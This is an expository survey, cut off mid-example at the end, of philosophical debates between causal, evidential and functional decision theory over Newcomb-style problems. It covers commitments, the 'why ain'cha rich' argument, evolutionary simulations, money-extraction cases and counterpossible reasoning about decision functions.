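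A traveller who has committed to paying the driver who rescues her will pay. She thinks paying is irrational, but also that she is no longer the kind of person who could walk away. Schmied compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, which can get someone out of bed even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. He says it is an empirical question whether people could keep the commitment if it meant dying, as it would in MacAskill's Bomb case.

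The proposal covers only one of FDT's departures from CDT. Schmied separates the question of whether an agent should keep to an earlier policy from that of how she should work out what depends on her choice. An agent who follows EDT, for example, cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma without any prior commitment.

Schmied thinks his proposal improves on Global CDT, which splits a single insight into separate verdicts on characters, rules and dispositions. Global CDT may also fail in situations that an agent never anticipated. If she had no disposition about a bet before a coin landed tails, she will see no value in acquiring one afterwards. Under the great commitment, she would then work out what she would have wanted to bind herself to.

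It isn't obvious that the great commitment is good by definition. A causal reasoner has reason to commit herself only where doing so can still affect what happens. Like the agent who rewrites her procedure at noon on Monday, she would do better to exclude from her commitment any predictor that has already scanned her. Schmied thinks this exclusion makes little practical difference, because he believes nobody has been predicting people closely enough. But in many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already predicted the agent that closely.

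It is also unclear what the commitment requires. One reader asked whether it now required saying "$9" in every $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split the money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Insisting on $9 is profitable against someone who will accept $1, but if the other player has also committed to insisting on $9, both get nothing. So whether a commitment would have been good to make can depend on what other people have committed to.

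Schmied doesn't fully believe in commitment theory. He thinks it fails because explaining why the committed act is correct requires metaphysics, and that FDT's advocates are closer to the truth. He offers the proposal mainly to get sceptics to take the recommendations of FDT's advocates seriously.

Wei Dai objected that this gives up the meaning of "rational", and he considers keeping that meaning more important than making the recommendations palatable. On a more elegant account, people should do what is rational at all times, and until that account is ruled out, he doesn't want to concede that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answered that it can help to start with smaller claims, and that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments. But if the rational choice differs from the act it was rational to commit to, the agent still needs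 to know which to follow.

### If no commitment was ever made

We can test whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and checking whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "rational", causal and functional theorists can still agree on the payoffs and which contract to sign before the predictor arrives.

Suppose a woman facing the boxes has never heard of the problem and has made no prior commitment. She asks a causal theorist and a functional theorist what to do. The causal theorist tells her to take both boxes, and the functional theorist tells her to leave the $1,000 if the predictor has modelled her reasoning. She can't follow both recommendations, so their disagreement is more than verbal.

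Under global CDT, she should clearly take both boxes, while recognising that she would have been better off as a different sort of person. Schmied's commitment theory is less help, because she never made the great commitment and making it now would be too late to affect the box. If she should still act as though she had made it, that must be for some reason other than the commitment itself.

Functional theorists often object to CDT because it advises its followers to adopt some other procedure. Demski argues that separating acts, policies and procedures only makes this objection clearer, since the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should choose the best acts. The argument needs a premise like Gauthier's, that if it is rational to adopt a procedure, the acts it produces are rational too.

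A causal theorist can reject that premise without contradicting herself, just as a utilitarian can advise people not to think like utilitarians. She may find it obvious that people shouldn't do what they know will make things worse, but much less obvious that they shouldn't adopt a policy that will sometimes require it. The functional theorist finds it strange that a correct standard of choice would tell people to stop using it. Distinguishing criteria from procedures helps show where the two disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

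In a discussion of Bomb, Dai imagined someone who had made no commitment saying that, given her selfish values, she should do what is best for herself now. He wasn't sure how to reply unless those values could somehow turn out to be mistaken. By selfishness he means concern for the particular person she finds herself to be, as opposed to her copies or simulations. UDT can't represent that concern, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me". On Dai's account, then, the disagreement about what she should do now is partly about whose outcomes she has reason to care about.

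## Whether winning more money shows that a choice is rational

One-boxers can argue for their choice without mentioning commitments or decision functions. They usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and it seems odd that the rational choice should be the one that leaves people with less money. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt that Lewis reported hearing from one-boxers.

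### The argument from riches

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, distinguishes two ways of stating the argument. In the simpler one, the predictor is right 90% of the time:

1. One-boxing has the highest expected return, at $900,000 against $101,000.
2. A choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational choice.

This assumes what it sets out to prove. An expected return calculated in this way is just the evidential expected utility, so the second premise is EDT itself. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

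1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So in Newcomb's problem EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

Both sides accept the first premise. Causalists reject the second because they have another explanation for why one-boxers end up richer. Lewis wrote that two-boxers never had a million to take, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He called the reward a pre-reward to make clear that the irrational choice doesn't cause it.

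Lewis hoped to show that one-boxers had to accept this explanation, because a predictor could do the same to them. He imagined the predictor announcing that from now on he would leave the million for people he expected to make the choice that EDT condemns. But once the agent believes the announcement, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT recommends it. The choice would have to be both rational and irrational by EDT's standard, so no predictor can carry out this policy. A follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, as she chooses, that her theory's advice goes with poverty and the alternative with a fortune, whereas two-boxers are in that position every time. Lewis regretfully concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff, in which each could consistently keep its own view of whether the money shows that a choice is rational.

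### Equal opportunities

Wells defends the causalist explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Blue-eyed people tend to take one box, and everyone else tends to take both. The blue-eyed people get much richer because they have better opportunities, even though they make worse use of them by leaving $1,000 behind whenever they take one box. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers if the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

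The comparison isn't perfect, because EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb if the agent knows her own eye colour, since she then learns nothing about the box from her choice. But the case shows that the richer group may choose worse.

Wells still thinks that wealth is a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. He therefore looks for a problem with equal opportunities in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. In his problem, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it.

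| | Cheque in the box | Bill in the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Buy the box | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

So far nobody would buy. Now a predictor arrives after the distributor has closed the box, predicts whether the agent will buy it, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
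- If it holds the bill and he expects her to buy it, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose an evidentialist, Eva, thinks the predictor is infallible. If she sees the light on, she is certain that the box holds the cheque if she buys it, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an average gain of $2,667. If she sees the light off, buying the box means an average loss of $3,667, and taking it for free means a certain loss of $4,000. Eva will therefore buy the box whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand, when she would much rather not buy. So she pays the $2,000, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average.

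Casey, a causalist, looks at the light and takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and she gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both women the same chances, so Wells thinks Casey is richer because she chooses better. He suggests that causalists now put the question "why ya poor?" to their opponents.

An evidentialist might object that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself to a plan. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either.

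Ahmed's standard gives evidentialists a better reply. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, attributes to Ahmed the view that one person's greater wealth counts against another's rationality only if they faced the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Eva and Casey don't face the same choice, because Eva expects to buy the box if she looks, which makes looking worth −$2,000 to her, while it is worth $1,000 to Casey. Given what Eva expects of herself, paying the fee is her better option. Among people who have seen the same light, whether on or off, the buyers are richer by $333 on average.

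Buyers do better under each light but worse overall because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three-quarters of the time. (Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.) The buyers' advantage under each light comes entirely from how the predictor sorts people, as it did with the homeowners who got the termite letter. So Ahmed's standard protects EDT from the charge of inconsistency. But an evidentialist who accepts it and also points to her winnings in Newcomb's problem has to explain why winnings matter there but not here, where Casey gets $24,000 further ahead of Eva every year if they play monthly.

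Elga's (2020) *Newcomb University* suggests that how a writer tells these stories strongly influences which side looks foolish. In one of its stories, a causalist professor keeps putting his finger in predictive electrical outlets. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him when he does and would shock him harder if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it doesn't shock him, and would play a pleasant tune if he touched it. Touching is the dominant act, but everyone who touches an outlet gets a shock and nobody else does.

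His evidentialist colleague wants to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. A device gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that the colleague would not fire today. The visitor remembers last week and begs her not to shoot. The colleague covers her ears when the visitor tries to say what happened.

Both professors look absurd, but their decisions differ only in the details, and nearly every decision theorist's view supports one professor or the other. Elga suspects that readers don't fully believe the stories and half suspect that the outlet is ordinary. If so, defenders of each theory need to explain away the intuition against it as well as argue for their answer.

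### Wealth held and wealth created

Causalists could deny that rational choice has anything to do with getting rich, but Gallow looks for a less drastic reply in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe first says that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the circumstances that usually go with that choice. Erica reminds her of a game with two doors, in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door he expects the player not to open. Whichever door Chloe opens, she can expect $20 from it and could have expected $80 from the other, so both choices are irrational by her test.

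Chloe eventually settles on comparing how much each choice wastes:

Waste = what the alternative would have earned − what the choice earned

She averages the money wasted by the choice and by its alternative, both over the circumstances that usually go with the choice actually made. A choice is irrational if the alternative wastes less on average. Opening either door wastes an average of $60, so she may open either.

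The measure also applies to a game with two envelopes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is empty otherwise.

| Choice | Average winnings | What the alternative would have earned | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
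| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe compares the one-boxer to a man who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. He is rich, but we wouldn't ask him for investment advice.

Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune grew when she chose. Chloe answers that the predictor could have paid the million into the one-boxer's bank account the day before. The one-boxer's fortune would then not grow at all when she left the $1,000 behind, yet this version of the game seems no different in any way that matters.

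A drawback of Chloe's view is that she has to take X in the envelope game, even though she knows that people who take Y end up with twice as much on average. Erica is still not persuaded, because she thinks she deserves credit for the million. Leaving the thousand behind was good evidence that the million was there, although it didn't cause the million to be there.

Gallow's measure shows that a causalist can connect rationality with success. It can't persuade an evidentialist, though, because it calculates what a choice "created" by holding the contents of the boxes fixed, a step she already objects to.

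### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a drug by changing only the treatment and recording what happens to the disease. In Newcomb's problem, the theorist can change either people's act or their decision theory. If she changes only the act and holds the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one. If she changes the theory before the predictor examines them, those with a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure a causal effect, so Greene thinks that someone who cares about causation can still favour one-boxing, and that the dispute is about which experiment matters.

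Greene prefers to test decision theories by how well people do when they follow them. He argues that it would be strange for rational people to do worse than others once differences in ability, belief and luck are removed. He also denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality itself, because the reward depends only on which choice is predicted.

In a fair trial of decision theories, the agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and their theory must affect their rewards only through what it leads them to do. If a demon kills people for following CDT, their deaths are not evidence against CDT, just as a flu drug may work well even if someone poisons all the patients who take it.

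Greene's approach supports one-boxing only if changing a person's decision theory could change the prediction. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, he says, the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar idea of fairness when they claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. They count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour, including what she would have done in other circumstances within the same problem. Suppose an eccentric pays a million dollars to everyone who follows alphabetical decision theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and pays them whatever they pick. This problem is unfair because no behaviour would earn a follower of FDT the money. Newcomb's predictor also rewards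 followers of alphabetical decision theory, but only because they take one box, which followers of any theory could do.

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this definition of fairness isn't neutral, because which problems count as fair varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causalist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that there is a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but thinks only someone who already accepted FDT would choose that reading.

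The ranking also depends on whether one compares people who face the same problem or compares results over a lifetime. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin a man unless he pays $1. Among people who face this demand, followers of CDT do far better, because they pay while followers of FDT refuse and are ruined. But blackmailers who can predict their victims make fewer demands of people who would refuse, so followers of FDT may do better over a lifetime. A reader of Schwarz's essay argued that if the blackmailer is reliable, being disposed to refuse prevents a threat more often than it leads to ruin.

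Schwarz agrees about the averages for selfish people. He would rather test theories across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, and he thinks CDT generally wins on that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

The agents' desires also make a difference. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay the blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate. If Schwarz were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cared about other people.

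He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A causal reasoner in his place doesn't have children and has a much better life.

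A functional decision theorist could object that this comparison leaves out the sons who never exist because their fathers chose differently. But then she has to explain why a man who certainly exists should give them any weight, and she can't do that by appealing to winnings alone.

### A contest and a performance measure

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to avoid some of this philosophical argument with a computer simulation in which successful agents multiply. The first contest was a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. A third of them followed FDT, a third always defected, as followers of CDT would, and a third always cooperated. If both players cooperated, they got 7 points each, and if both defected, they got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1.

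Before playing, each agent received a signal about her opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random.

In this set-up, followers of FDT cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another follower of FDT. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually took over the population. This happened even when defectors began with a large majority, although it then took longer and depended on the random changes of type. When the signal's accuracy was 60% or less, followers of FDT always defected and so did no better than followers of CDT, but they began to win at around 65%.

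Topper's second contest used Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a 99% accurate predictor, and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. Followers of FDT left the smaller prize when they saw both boxes full. They could expect 9,910 a round, against 1,100 for followers of CDT, and quickly took over. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, followers of FDT took over in three of six runs.

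In a third contest, agents tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. This result is less informative because Topper's CDT agents did not try to predict one another. Topper acknowledges that their reasoning was rather shallow.

The first two contests show that FDT can work in a program, and that its followers can do well among agents who can read one another. But the results follow closely from the contests' design. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's type causes the signal, and causalists already accept that an agent benefits from being a type that others will cooperate with. Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who cooperate when they recognise one another, would have done much the same. So would followers of EDT, whom Topper left out because of the theory's problems and unpopularity. The prisoner's dilemma therefore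 gives no reason to prefer FDT to these other views.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a theory, perhaps through education. On his measure, the best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if two assumptions hold. First, whichever theory people adopt, they have correct beliefs about the quantities they need to calculate to follow it. Second, the theory affects their utility only through what they do. Under the same assumptions, the best theory is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises her own utility instead of using population averages. Suppose 70% of people would be better off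 smoking and the rest would be better off not smoking. Under CDT, as Sjölander defines it, everyone smokes, while under personal decision theory each person does what is better for her. It isn't surprising that personal decision theory does best, since the first assumption gives each agent perfect knowledge of what each act would bring her.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, because the agent's theory then affects her winnings through the prediction as well as through her act. The theorems no longer apply, and agents who follow EDT can earn more than agents who follow CDT.

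### A sale that causal reasoners expect to profit from

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that she took all the money on offer. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a case where this excuse is harder to use. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

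The seller never expects him to buy both boxes, so at least one of them must contain $3. His credences that the first box is full and that the second is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. On causal grounds, buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Buying nothing is worth $0, so if he follows CDT, he buys a box. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left that box empty. On average he gets

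0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

He expects a profit from each purchase and loses a quarter on average. Followers of EDT buy nothing and lose nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that on Tuesday he would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He therefore loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

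A causalist can reply that the opportunities are still unequal. If the buyer usually declines, the seller usually expects him to, so the buyer usually walks away from two full boxes. Gallow states his measure of waste only for choices between two options, but we can use it to compare buying a particular box with buying nothing. People who buy the box waste $0.25 on average. If the seller's mistakes fall equally on both boxes, people who decline would have gained about $1.63 on average by buying it, so they waste much more. By this standard, the people who lose money are choosing well. This position is consistent, but it relies heavily on the distinction between wealth held and wealth created, because everyone in this case was free to keep what they came with.

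Causalists can also point out that the buyer would make money if he chose the box by tossing a coin and the seller couldn't predict how it would land. The box he bought would then be full at least half the time, for an average profit of at least $0.50. But he doesn't have that option, and Meacham's objection to excuses about binding applies here too.

The best reply to Monday's offer is that EDT has the same problem. Eva, the EDT agent in Wells's example, also pays to avoid a choice that she knows she would make later but now hopes not to make. Since agents who follow either theory can pay to escape their own later reasoning, this behaviour alone is no reason to prefer EDT or CDT, though it may be a reason to prefer a theory that evaluates whole plans.

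### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's two-stage case directly challenges the dominance argument for two-boxing. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After she chooses, but before she learns what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain the predictor has foreseen her choice.

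| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, she should clearly bet on "right". But whatever the prediction, each plan that includes this bet leaves her $50 worse off than the plan that reverses both of her choices. So if she follows CDT one stage at a time, she carries out a dominated plan. Ahmed argues that any reason never to choose a dominated act is equally a reason never to carry out a dominated series of acts. He thinks that if causalists have to give up the rule for series, they have no good reason to keep it for single acts.

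Schwarz defends CDT in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Causalists avoid dominated acts because an agent should make the most of what she can control. At each stage she controls only her present choice, so she should treat her later choices as she would another person's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both be better off if both had cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

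His answer explains why the rule for single acts doesn't extend to series of acts. The agent also doesn't lose money here. If she takes one box and bets on "right", she almost certainly gets $125, although her plan is dominated.

Schwarz still finds something puzzling, because the agent learns nothing relevant and her aims don't change between the two stages. One might expect a plan that is rational to choose to be rational to carry out, a requirement decision theorists call dynamic consistency. Schwarz tests this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* by letting the agent toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it, but not how it will land.

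Suppose first that she can choose her whole plan at once. If she settles on taking one box and betting on "right", she expects the $100 to be there, so taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" then looks better. Every other plan without the coin similarly makes some alternative look better once she settles on it. The only plan she can settle on without wanting to change it is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which earns $75 on average.

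Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. At the first stage she knows she will later bet on "right", whatever she does now. Taking one box then gives her $125, and if she took both, she would expect to get only $25. So she can settle on one box. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent with several stable choices like this should pick the best of them, so she ends up with $125. This departs from the plan she would have chosen and leaves her $50 better off.

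A more permissive version of CDT counts any stable choice as rational, so it also allows her to carry out the original plan. Schwarz shows that if his preferred version rejects a plan it would have chosen, then having control over the whole plan is bad news about what the predictor has done. Here the bad news is that a predictor who expects a coin toss puts money in the box only half the time. His proof doesn't settle some unusual cases in which the agent can't tell what she would do later.

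Gallow replied with a case that is harder to excuse. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A follows C). The predictor has left empty the box he expects her to end up with, and has put $100 in the box after it and a bill for $100 in the box before it.

Suppose she has picked A, and let x be her credence that she will keep it. On causal grounds, keeping A is worth $100x − $100 and exchanging it for B is worth $100x − $60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so she pays to exchange. If the predictor foresaw this, B is empty and she has lost $60. She could have picked B at the start and kept it without paying anything.

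Schwarz answered that the agent can't rationally settle on any plan in this case. She should remain undecided, and something other than reasoning will determine which box she picks. If the predictor can't foresee which box that will be, each prediction is equally likely and she should keep whatever box she has. If he can foresee it, Schwarz agreed that she has to pay the $60 and found the case worrying.

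## Whether a decision and its prediction depend on the same function

The winnings of FDT agents against good predictors support FDT only if the theory specifies which predictions would change with the agent's choice. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence to do this, the relation between processes that match because they compute the same function. Critics doubt that anyone has explained what it means to suppose that a function gives a different output, or how to tell whether two processes compute the same function.

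### Supposing that a function gives another answer

If a functional reasoner's decision function outputs "one box", she can evaluate taking both boxes only by using a counterpossible, a supposition that couldn't be true.

The standard theory of counterfactuals, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, does not help her. On that theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every conditional that starts from A is true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. On the theory, it is true that if he had succeeded we would have been surprised, but also that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Likewise, the agent can conclude that if her function had output "both boxes", the opaque box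 would have been empty, and also that it would have been full.

Some logicians therefore add impossible worlds to the theory. Huang and Wen sort these worlds into kinds. Gold couldn't have had atomic number 50, but someone can imagine that it did and still reason by ordinary logic. Imagining a contradiction leads to worlds where logic fails, and where a claim can be true even though something that follows from it is false.

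It is hard to work out what else would be true if a false sum were true. If the agent gives up an axiom of arithmetic, she can keep her logic, but she must decide which axiom to give up and what else changes with it. If she keeps every axiom, she has a contradiction, and she can't use the logic to work out whether the box is full. So with a logic of this kind, she doesn't have to accept every counterpossible, but she still needs some other way to decide which ones to accept.

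Schwarz raises three more specific worries in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions, but usually to derive a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows along the way. Everything follows from a false sum. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7335. It is also 7336, so 7336 equals 7335. Subtracting 7335 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million then implies that a box with $1,000,000 in it holds the same amount as an empty one. If FDT's suppositions work like this, they can't favour either choice.

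Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still be probabilities. The rules of probability require her to be certain of anything that follows from what she is certain of. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she couldn't calculate anything if she wondered whether 0 equals 1. But basic arithmetic can imply that her function doesn't have the output she is supposing it has.

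His remaining worry is about what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT's output is different. Philosophers understand fairly well what it is to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but a function's output isn't tied to a time or place. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and a different act in another. It is unclear whether the agent can imagine the first recommendation changing while the second stays the same. If she can't, she may end up choosing an act here because of the benefits of choosing differently in the other problem.

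Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Their agent needs answers to narrow questions, not a complete theory of the impossible. For example, she needs to know how this predictor's prediction would change if her function had a different output. People seem to handle such questions reasonably well.

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski answers the worry about probability by citing logical induction, a method of assigning sensible credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method allows an agent to have orderly credences without being certain of everything her knowledge implies. But so far it has yielded only conditionals that are closer to EDT's than to FDT's. Demski calls the lack of a definition of logical counterfactuals a grave difficulty, and says it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.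 He first argued that CDT couldn't avoid it either, because physics is mathematics too, but withdrew that argument after a reader pointed out that a physical system can have well-defined causal counterfactuals.

### Which function the agent supposes to be different

People may find these questions manageable because they aren't imagining anything impossible. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that "my decision function" is ambiguous in the same way as "the winning number". If 7 won the raffle, 7 could not have been 8, but the winning number could have been 8. Likewise, the particular function an agent runs could not have had a different output, but she could have run a different function. If she supposes only that her function, whichever it was, returned "both boxes", she is supposing something possible. Schwarz had already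 suggested something similar, that she suppose herself to be the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

According to Kocurek, the impossible reading matters only for an agent who would stay certain that she runs a particular function even while supposing that the function gave a different answer. Few people know their own decision procedure that well, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind.

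For those agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. A logician who rejects classical logic doesn't mean quite what a classical theorist means by "not", but the theorist can describe her credences with ordinary probabilities if he keeps the two meanings apart. Similarly, someone who supposes that a sum has a different answer is considering what would be true if the symbols meant something slightly different. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but the symbols can be reinterpreted in many ways, and Kocurek leaves it to context to settle which are reasonable. FDT's advice depends on that choice, since one reinterpretation might change both the agent's function and the predictor's model, while another might change only the function.

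Kocurek, himself a causal theorist, says that the possible reading still gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. That is plausible, because a predictor who examined an agent with a different function would have made a different prediction. But the reading has its own problem in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the agent had run a different function, it doesn't follow that her twin would have done so too, and without that link she has no reason to cooperate.

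### Predictors who don't model the agent

Even if FDT's suppositions make sense, they may seldom favour taking one box. MacAskill observes that a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's decision function. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or know how the agent acted in the past, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour.

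Suppose the predictor relies on a trait of this kind, such as where the agent was born, without revealing which trait it is, and correctly predicts the choices of 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. EDT recommends taking one box, because the expected payoff is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. But where the agent was born doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, so FDT seems to treat the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion case and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

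(The secrecy matters because, as with Neal's groups, EDT would also take both boxes if she knew the trait and knew whether she had it.)

Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence of the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the function's output. He thinks FDT may reasonably take both boxes in a problem that is only evidential, and he is willing to accept that result here. He adds that nationality might not be a purely statistical matter. Suppose that 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, and that the agent is one of them. If she supposes that her reasoning had led her to take one box, she may have to suppose the same about the rest of that 10%. If 45% of Scots take one box and the predictor goes by the majority, the extra 10% would be enough to fill the boxes of all Scots, but it wouldn't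 be enough if only 20% take one box.

Predictions based on past behaviour are harder to classify. If the predictor saw her take one box in a similar game last year, that choice and this year's may both be outputs of one function, but on slightly different inputs. FDT doesn't yet specify whether she should imagine last year's choice changing along with this year's, a question Schwarz asked about other problems.

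### Where dependence begins and ends

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes small differences matter too much. If a physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts money in it, FDT would treat the process like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. If somebody instead looks at the process and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one box, although the correlation is the same. The process could also grow gradually more complicated until it amounts to a person making predictions, and at some point a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

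A reader of the essay denied that adding an observer would make FDT switch, because what the observer sees still doesn't depend on the agent's decision. The reader also argued that any theory that picks the best option will have sudden switches. For example, if the price of a hotel rises gradually, at some point a traveller will prefer a different hotel.

The hotel comparison is only a partial answer. At the moment the traveller switches, the two hotels are equally good, so she loses almost nothing if she picks the wrong one. But if subjunctive dependence has no degrees, then with a 99% predictor FDT jumps from preferring both boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000.

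FDT can avoid this jump if dependence comes in degrees. Let r be how much the agent thinks the output "one box" raises the chance of a full box. She should take one box if r × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, and at r = 0.001 she is indifferent, like the traveller. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that errors weaken the dependence without removing it. FDT still needs a way to measure r for a predictor who only partly understands her.

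An agent who uses functional decision theory needs some way to tell whether two processes compute the same function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator wouldn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which function the foreign machine computes. Whether a predictor has run the agent's function would then also depend on how somebody interprets the symbols. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might compute her function too, and she would have to consider how the economy would differ if she took both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

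Another reader replied that the calculators are equivalent under a simple translation, and that this is all FDT needs. A simulation of an agent still predicts what she will do if it outputs its answer in French. That seems right about the calculators, but a sufficiently complicated translation could match almost anything to a calculator, including the economy. Demski agrees that a successful account must rule out such matches. He also thinks that anyone who explains minds as computations needs facts about which computations are taking place, whether or not they accept FDT.

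Requiring an exact match between programs would be too strict. A contributor to the forum discussion *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that even solving the problem of counterpossibles would give only "Self-FDT", which cooperates reliably only with exact copies of itself. Determining when two different programs are similar enough to cooperate is a separate unsolved problem.

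### The father who faced the same choice

Too much dependence can be as much of a problem as too little. Schwarz's Procreation case concerns a man whose father may have followed FDT. Suppose the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60, and never existing at 0, and his credence that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own is one half.

- If FDT's output is "have children", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 60.
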